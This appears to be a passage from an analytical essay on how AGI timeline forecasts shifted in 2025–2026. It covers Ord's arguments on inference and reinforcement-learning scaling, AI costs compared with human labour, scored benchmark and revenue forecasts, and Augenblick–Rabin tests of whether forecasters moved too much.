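Wiblin took his numbers from Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, which compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ord assumed that Anthropic had built 3.7 from that version.

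He plotted the reasoning model's score on each benchmark against the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it wrote, using a logarithmic scale. The points fell roughly on a straight line, with the older model slightly below it. The vertical gap between the older model and the line shows how much the training helped when both models wrote equally long answers. The rest of the improvement came from moving along the line to longer answers, which were up to 30 times as long on the first test below. These are the gains in percentage points:

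| Benchmark | Training, at equal length | Longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Two researchers at Epoch AI had used the same data to attribute only about half of the improvement to longer thinking. They compared the older model with the new one when its thinking was switched off, and attributed the whole difference to training. But even with thinking off, the new model's answers were about twice as long as the older model's, so Ord attributed part of that difference to longer thinking.

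Ord's figures help identify which gains users have to pay for with every question. They don't show that the older model would have improved this much if Anthropic had let it think longer, because the ability to use long chains of thought came from the training. In a February update to Wiblin's account, 80,000 Hours (2026) reported a similar objection from several AI researchers. Older models almost never completed software tasks that take people more than about ten minutes, however long they were given to think, whereas newer ones can often complete tasks that take hours.

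### The returns on reinforcement learning

Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, started with a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. Each covers a hundredfold increase in computing power. With more thinking time, o1's score on a mathematics exam rose from about 20% to 80%. With more reinforcement learning, it rose from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much. Away from the extremes, we can write this as

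$$\text{score} = c + b\,\log_{10} I + \tfrac{b}{2}\,\log_{10} R$$

where $I$ is the computing power spent on each question, $R$ is the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, and $b$ is about 30 percentage points. Multiplying $R$ by 10,000 adds $2b$, the same as multiplying $I$ by only 100.

Ord checked this against later models. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1. By the formula, that should have the same effect as $\sqrt{10}$, or about three, times as much thinking, and o3 did match o1's scores with about a third as many tokens.

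Ord also compared reinforcement learning with pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining as the one before. Older research suggests that matching the gain from one such step takes about 1,000 times as much thinking, which by his rule requires a million times as much reinforcement learning.

Companies could at first afford tenfold increases in reinforcement learning because they started from almost nothing. In Ord's example, the increase from o1 to o3 raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. xAI's figures for Grok 4 suggested that the company had reached this point in July 2025. Ord expected other companies to get one or two more jumps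 from reinforcement learning before it became too expensive.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord also argued that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information than pretraining for the same computing power. During most of pretraining, a model can learn about 3 bits from each token. In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, it learns at most one bit per attempt. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token if an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, and a hundred times less if it takes a million.

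This is a limit on what a model could learn and doesn't measure how much it does learn. Ord acknowledged that much of the text on the internet is of little use, while knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful. The argument also doesn't explain why the o1 curve for reinforcement learning was less steep. If reinforcement learning were always a million times less efficient, its curve would start much further to the right on a logarithmic chart but could rise just as steeply.

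Ord suspected that the main effect would be narrower progress, with models improving at what companies trained them to do but gaining fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere. That would help explain why the gains of 2025 hadn't spread to messy work.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord read his slopes from a few points on company charts, and that better training methods can change those slopes. In one study, an improved method had more than twice the slope of a standard one, though the study used far less computing power than o1 did. Doubling the slope in Ord's formula would make reinforcement learning as effective as longer thinking, so his figure of 10,000 would fall to 100.

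### What AI costs compared with people

In his last analysis of the year, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asked whether METR's longer time horizons were becoming unaffordable. He used a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon grows with the amount spent on each task, and divided that amount by the horizon to get the model's cost for work that would take a human an hour.

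At their most economical, the models cost from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Near the limit of their abilities, the hourly cost rose to $13 for Grok 4, $120 for GPT-5 and $350 for o3. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He warned that METR had estimated OpenAI's prices from those of o1, so the true figures could be several times lower.

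Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains that a company's AI bill can rise because AI is doing larger tasks or because it costs more relative to a person doing the same work. Suppose AI does a one-hour job for $3 that would cost $100 with a person, and later does a ten-hour job for $30 that would cost $1,000. Spending per task rises tenfold, but AI still costs 3% as much as the person. AI becomes less competitive only if that percentage rises. Redwood illustrated the point with invented data.

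A separate Redwood analysis then used METR's records to calculate the cost of AI work as a percentage of the cost of human labour. For each model, it took the tasks the model had completed that were close in length to its 50% time horizon, and divided the estimated price of the tokens used by the cost of human labour. The result stayed around 3% as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Even when the analysis counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human price, horizons doubled about every three months.

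Redwood got a different answer from Ord mainly because of how METR calculates horizons. Successes on very long tasks raise a model's horizon, so Ord's method uses a budget large enough for those tasks but divides it by the horizon, which is shorter than they are. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, whereas Ord's method required a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

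Redwood's method measures something closer to what an employer would want to know, but its token prices are estimates, and a model may succeed mostly on tasks that happen to be cheap for it. Including failed attempts raised the figures for o1 and o3 but still didn't produce an upward trend.

Prices also fall quickly after a new ability first appears. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of the FrontierMath problems. The April 2025 model used about 43 million tokens, and the December model used about 5 million. The December model had a higher price per token, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three in eight months, equivalent to about five in a year. Across different tasks, Epoch estimated that prices usually fall by a factor of five to ten a year, although benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the smaller, cheaper models.

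### Wiblin's retraction

By July 2026, Wiblin had withdrawn much of the cost argument because of the Redwood figure. He no longer expected the cost of longer thinking to hold AI back significantly in the next few years, though he noted that the figure came from one analysis of one benchmark. He also thought that, because AI cost only 3% as much as a person, a company could let it think roughly 30 times as long before the costs were equal, which might bring a further one-time improvement.

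He still accepted the other half of his January explanation. AI's continuing difficulty with messy tasks, such as running a shop, was the only 2026 development that he counted in favour of longer timelines. He counted five others in favour of shorter ones, and overall he shortened his AGI forecast by about one year.

The fast progress of 2026 makes costs a weaker explanation for the longer forecasts of 2025, though it doesn't refute Ord, who expected an appreciable slowdown in 2027 or later. Wiblin's use of Ord's work shows the argument was persuasive by January, but most of the forecasts in the table had already moved by then.

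### How one curve supported opposite updates

METR's data can lead one forecaster to lengthen their timelines and another to shorten them, depending on what each expected. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025, and GPT-5 came out 164 days later. Here are three expectations a forecaster could have had for GPT-5 and how each would have led them to react.

| Expectation in February | Horizon expected in August | Reaction to the actual 2.3 hours |
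|---|---|---|
| The long-run trend, doubling every 210 days | 1.6 hours | Shorten |
| The faster recent trend, doubling every four months | 2.4 hours | No change |
| A jump from new training methods | 8 hours | Lengthen |

Greenblatt gave the third possibility enough weight to lengthen his timelines, even though he knew progress was faster than the historical rate. A reader of the same post who trusted only the long-run trend could have shortened their own.

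The 95% interval for METR's GPT-5 estimate includes the first two expectations but not the third. So the measurement was good evidence against a jump, but it couldn't show which of the two trends was right.

In 2026, horizons kept doubling about every four months. Kokotajlo had thought a slowdown was likely, so he moved his forecast earlier. Wiblin had expected that pace to continue, so it didn't change his forecast.

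### Stated reasons and actual causes

A forecaster's explanation is evidence about what moved them, but people don't always know why they find an argument convincing. In February 2025, for example, Kokotajlo suspected that the slowdown in pretraining had made him receptive to the benchmarks-and-gaps argument. The table lists this as a change in modelling, but disappointing AI progress may have been the underlying cause.

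The effect of a modelling change is easier to demonstrate, because someone can rerun the program with only that change. This is how we know that one bug in the April 2025 model shifted its output by nine months. But a rerun shows only what moved the model's output. Lifland still had to decide how much to trust that output, and he chose many of the inputs using the same judgment that produced his overall forecast.

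Greenblatt's explanation has better support than most because he wrote down beforehand what would change his mind. A few weeks before GPT-5 came out, he guessed that its horizon would be 2.75 hours. He said that more than six hours would indicate fast progress, and that a result below the trend would be strong evidence against it. The actual horizon was 2.3 hours, and he reacted much as he had said he would.

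His case also shows why it's risky to attribute a forecast change to the latest news. By July he had already become more doubtful, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had been slightly disappointing and OpenAI hadn't released anything much better than o3 for programming. He even worried that he hadn't adjusted his forecast enough. Someone going only by the date of his August post would credit GPT-5 with the whole change, which had started months earlier.

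The problem is much worse for Metaculus. METR's first paper, *AI 2027*, the release of o3, Patel's essay, GPT-5 and Ord's first estimates all came between the February and October readings of the strong question. The passage of time also accounts for about half of the total lengthening by January. Since most forecasters gave no reasons, nearly any explanation fits the change between the two readings.

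The cases are also not independent. Kokotajlo cited Greenblatt, and Wiblin cited Ord, Patel and the AI Futures Project. When several people repeat one argument, they may appear to have reached the same conclusion separately.

Opinion can also shift suddenly when AI is improving steadily. 80,000 Hours suggested in February that AI agents might have become good enough to be worth using at work, so many people noticed the progress at once. It thought both the pessimism of October 2025 and the renewed excitement were probably excessive. Claude Opus 4.5 scored slightly below the trend line on Epoch's index, which is consistent with steady improvement.

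## Whether the updates were calibrated

80,000 Hours thinks forecasters were too gloomy in October 2025 and too excited afterwards, but this is hard to check because AGI hasn't arrived. Forecasters are calibrated if the events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Checking this takes many events, and AGI will arrive at most once. Someone who moved their median from 2030 to 2033 and back hasn't yet been right or wrong about either date. Even if AGI does arrive, that single outcome will be weak evidence about who forecasts well.

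We can already ask three narrower questions: whether forecasts about the next year or two were accurate, whether the changes in AGI forecasts were proportionate to the news behind them, and whether the evidence of 2026 supported the direction of those changes. The answers can differ, since a forecaster may react sensibly to bad news that later turns out to be unrepresentative.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

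AI Digest, an online publication about AI, ran a survey about the coming year from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced o3 while it was open. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, describes them as fairly junior. The group was unusually bullish about AI progress, with half expecting machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

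These are their median forecasts for five benchmarks. On RE-Bench, 1 is the level of human experts.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
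| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The respondents did well overall. Their worst error was on Cybench, partly because many of them expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores that might attract scrutiny.

The FrontierMath answers also show how people reacted to o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards, so respondents overreacted slightly but ended up much closer to the result.

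Forecasters did worse on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The survey form listed a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even someone who knew this and expected revenue to triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

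Respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%. The actual figure was 0.625%.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise for model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three happened. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before the question could resolve. The average Brier score for the three answers is 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% every time. Many respondents argued that AI would struggle to invent a truly new weapons threat, but a model could meet OpenAI's criteria by giving a novice substantial help.

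Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the seven numerical questions, about 77% of the ranges contained it, which is close to perfect calibration, though only 58% did on revenue. The overall match is weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems, because hundreds of people were forecasting the same seven outcomes.

Epoch AI compared the respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The first group averaged −0.014 on the accuracy score for benchmarks, and the second averaged 0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time. A year of benchmark results therefore gave no good reason to trust one group's AGI dates over the other's.

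Cotra, who came third, underestimated revenue as badly as the group did, with a forecast of $17 billion. But in a review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, whereas the group's medians were mostly too low. Her results run counter to the common complaint that AI does well on tests but disappoints in practice.

### Forecasts that reached into 2026

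The forecasts for 2026 were much too low. In October 2026 Todd scored predictions from the previous 18 months, including those he made on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel. The table combines some of his examples with the panel's published medians.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, 2026 | Median expert: 14%; Todd: 23% | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
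| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Median expert: 3.4 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualized revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027 | Median expert: 10%; Todd: 7% | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026 |

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, but only slightly. Anyone who read their six-month predictions as six to 18 months would have done well.

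AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median forecast of about 2054 for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In January 2026, Cotra's review listed writing a publishable paper for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal as something AI probably wouldn't manage by the end of 2026. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems.

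Not every miss in the table is equally informative. When the Forecasting Research Institute reported that GPT-5.2 had reached 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, which the median expert hadn't expected until the end of 2030, a commenter pointed out that the hard set contained 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and not all the same one, so together they already had three. Each extra problem adds almost seven percentage points, so small gains can look like years of progress. (Todd gives an even higher score for the end of 2025, 53%, which would be eight problems.)

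Todd also chose which forecasts to write about. Most of his misses have the same cause. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, and progress then continued at the faster rate. He had also extrapolated low benchmark scores in a straight line, although going from 2% to 4% can take about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%. Not all of his forecasts were too cautious. His median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high, and he correctly expected most of the economy to carry on as normal.

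Superforecasters had made the same mistake before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on 38 questions from its 2022 tournament, four of them about AI benchmarks or competitions. These are the probabilities forecasters gave to the actual outcomes.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
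| MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they don't simply underestimate technology. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that continued the current trend. That rule would have helped Todd too, if he had used the recent trend.

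The tournament is little help in deciding whose long-range views to trust, because accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100. The institute didn't compare accuracy with predicted AGI dates, but the AI Digest result suggests that this correlation is also weak.

### Why the next change should be unpredictable

Forecasts also have to be consistent over time, and we can check that without knowing when AGI will arrive. Let $\pi_t$ be the probability that a forecaster gives some event today. If they use their information well, then

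$$E[\pi_{t+1} \mid \text{everything known at } t] = \pi_t$$

A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. Greenblatt relied on this rule when GPT-5 brought no large jump.

The rule allows a forecast to be more likely to rise than to fall, or the reverse, as long as the less likely move is correspondingly larger. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives the example of a politician who will win an election unless he commits a gaffe. Each day without a gaffe makes his victory slightly more likely, so an observer can be fairly sure that the probability will rise a little tomorrow, but there is a small chance that it will collapse to zero. A forecast of AGI by a fixed deadline should usually fall a little each month, balanced by the small chance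 that AGI arrives that month and the probability jumps to 100%.

The rule is about probabilities, so it doesn't apply directly to median dates, which tend to drift later as time passes without AGI. Augenblick and Rabin also prove that if someone reports only the expected value of a quantity, no series of changes is irrational in itself, because we can't judge the size of the changes without knowing how uncertain the person was. The same problem applies to median dates, so Kokotajlo's medians of 2027, 2028, 2030 and then 2029 could all have been reasonable.

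If forecasters repeatedly move their AGI estimates earlier, they may be reacting too weakly to new evidence each time. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of experts and found that all of them had shortened their estimates in recent years. But these groups follow the same news, and one large surprise can move them all at once, so their agreement is much weaker evidence of underreaction than five independent shifts would be.

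The lengthening of timelines in 2025 at least ended the run of shortening forecasts. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project announced shorter timelines in a post subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Changing direction is a good sign under this rule, but it doesn't show that the changes were the right size.

### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin derived a test of size from the same rule. They measure how much a forecast moves by adding up its squared changes:

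$$m = \sum_t (\pi_{t+1} - \pi_t)^2$$

They measure uncertainty by $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is 0.25 when the forecaster says 50% and zero when they are certain. The fall in uncertainty between the first forecast and the last is

$$r = \pi_0(1-\pi_0) - \pi_T(1-\pi_T)$$

For a rational forecaster, $m$ and $r$ are equal on average. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins in turn and you forecast the chance of two heads. Your forecast starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, it drops to 0% and stays there, a movement of 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, your forecast rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the uncertainty you lost.

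If someone's forecasts keep changing without becoming more certain, they are moving too much. Overreacting to news can cause this, as can forgetting older evidence. Augenblick and Rabin examined forecasts by more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much on one event tended to have the same problem on others. Prices for sports events on Betfair, a large betting exchange, moved by about the right amount.

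### AGI before April 2030

To use the test on AGI, we need a yes-or-no event, such as AGI arriving before 4 April 2030. That date was the median on the strong Metaculus question in February 2025, so forecasters gave the event a 50% chance.

For later forecasts, we can draw a straight line between the lower quartile and the median. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus showed a 25% chance by 26 March 2028 and a 50% chance by 8 November 2030. Those dates are 957 days apart, and 4 April 2030 falls 739 days after the first, which gives

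$$25\% + 25\% \times \tfrac{739}{957} \approx 44\%$$

For March 2026, only the median forecast is known, which was September 2032. If we use the lower quartile from October 2025, which was October 2028, the same method gives about 35%.

| Date of forecast | Chance of AGI before April 2030 | Uncertainty | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 50% | 0.250 | |
| March 2026 | 35% | 0.228 | 0.0225 |
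| July or October 2026 | 44% | 0.246 | 0.0081 |

The total movement was about 0.031, but uncertainty fell by only about 0.004, so the crowd seems to have moved about eight times as much as it should have.

This is much weaker evidence than it looks. For a single step, the excess movement simplifies to

$$(\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)^2 - \big[\pi_t(1-\pi_t) - \pi_{t+1}(1-\pi_{t+1})\big] = (2\pi_t - 1)(\pi_t - \pi_{t+1})$$

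The first step started at exactly 50%, where $2\pi_t - 1$ is zero, so the 2025 fall would have added nothing to the excess however large it was. The excess of 0.027 comes entirely from the rebound. If the forecast had instead fallen another nine points, to 26%, the result would have been −0.027, and the crowd would have seemed to move too little. The positive result therefore shows only that the forecast moved back towards 50% once.

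A rational forecaster will often do this by chance. For a forecast that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that total movement above about 2.07 has less than a 5% chance, and they suspect the true cutoff is closer to 1.31. Their main test, which pools many forecasts, requires a total movement of at least 3, about a hundred times the movement here. Adding four more readings of the same Metaculus question raises the movement to about 0.058, which is still far too little. Changes in who is forecasting also add movement, even if every individual is rational.

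Greenblatt's forecasts avoid the membership problem. He gave full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 a 25% chance in January 2025, 15% in August and 26% the next spring. His movement was 0.022 while his uncertainty rose slightly, so he seems to have moved too much as well. But a test in August would have shown too little movement, because one modest change had reduced his uncertainty a good deal. Since the result depends so much on the last update, it is weak evidence of how well he forecasts.

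### How much evidence the changes needed

We learn more by separating the effect of news from the effect of waiting, as we did for the median in the earlier section on Metaculus. If we again spread the February 2025 probabilities evenly, we can calculate, for each later date, the probability a forecaster should have given for April 2030 if they had learned only that AGI hadn't arrived.

| Date of forecast | After waiting alone | Actual forecast |
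|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 44% | 33% |
| March 2026 | 40% | 35% |
| July or October 2026 | 33–36% | 44% |
| November 2026 | 33% | 50% |

By October 2025 the crowd's forecast had fallen 11 points below the waiting line. A drop that size is justified by evidence 1.6 times as likely if AGI comes after April 2030 as if it comes before. That is a modest amount of evidence for eight months that included GPT-5, the trial in which AI slowed programmers down, and the failure of agents to do ordinary office work. By the following March, the gap between the forecast and the waiting line had halved.

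By November 2026 the forecast was 17 points above the line, which requires evidence about twice as likely if AGI comes early as if it doesn't. The forecast had returned to its starting point of 50% even though more than a year and a half had passed without AGI, so the return reflects more evidence for early AGI than is apparent from the raw numbers.

These figures rely on linear interpolation and a borrowed quartile, so differences of a few points aren't meaningful. The direction of the gaps should still hold, because it doesn't depend on the fine details of the interpolation.

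### Overreaction, or evidence that changed

There is decent evidence that forecasters overreacted in 2025. Benchmark scores roughly matched the forecasts people made at the start of the year, and revenue was almost twice what they expected, so neither justified pessimism. The LEAP forecasts for 2026 were also far too low, and most of them date from the second half of 2025, when forecasters were pessimistic. This would be nearly conclusive evidence of overreaction if the same people had made higher forecasts in February. But LEAP only began that summer, and its experts were never as bullish as AI Digest's readers, so their forecasts might have been just as far off in February.

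Psychology offers some support too. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. A single model release is fairly weak evidence. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5's time horizon, for example, ran from about one hour to almost five. Revenue growth of nearly fivefold in a year was arguably stronger evidence, but few people moved their dates earlier because of it. The o3 announcement is an exception to the pattern, because it was strong evidence about FrontierMath and AI Digest's respondents still reacted slightly too much to it.

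Alternatively, forecasters may have responded sensibly to the evidence, which then changed. Progress in 2025 was slower than some of them had expected. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that it ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. Anyone who had thought a sudden jump possible also had to lengthen their timelines somewhat when it didn't come, and Greenblatt had said in advance roughly how he would react.

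In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning a system that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world if the humans had to work without AI. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called this degree of acceleration "very unexpected". All of them now think that such a researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Since even Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, did not foresee the acceleration in summer 2026, forecasters can hardly be blamed for missing it a year earlier.

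Lifland's changing view of his own forecast shows how unstable any judgment is at this stage. In April 2025 his median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while his group's model gave December 2028. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), he was glad he had chosen a later date than the model and thought 2030 now looked more accurate. Less than three months later, he expected AI to surpass human researchers in 2027. Such an AI could presumably also code, so the model's date now looks better than his 2030 median, even though the model did contain the flaws he had worried about.

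The evidence of overreaction is stronger for the crowd than for the named forecasters. Metaculus had gone 11 points below the waiting line by October and recovered about half of that by March, before most of the surprising evidence of 2026 had appeared. Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their forecasts for reasons they had published, some of which were corrections to plain mistakes in a model. Many forecasters had seen progress speed up in 2024 but kept expecting it to fall back towards the old rate. That was probably a more serious error than any overreaction to bad news.
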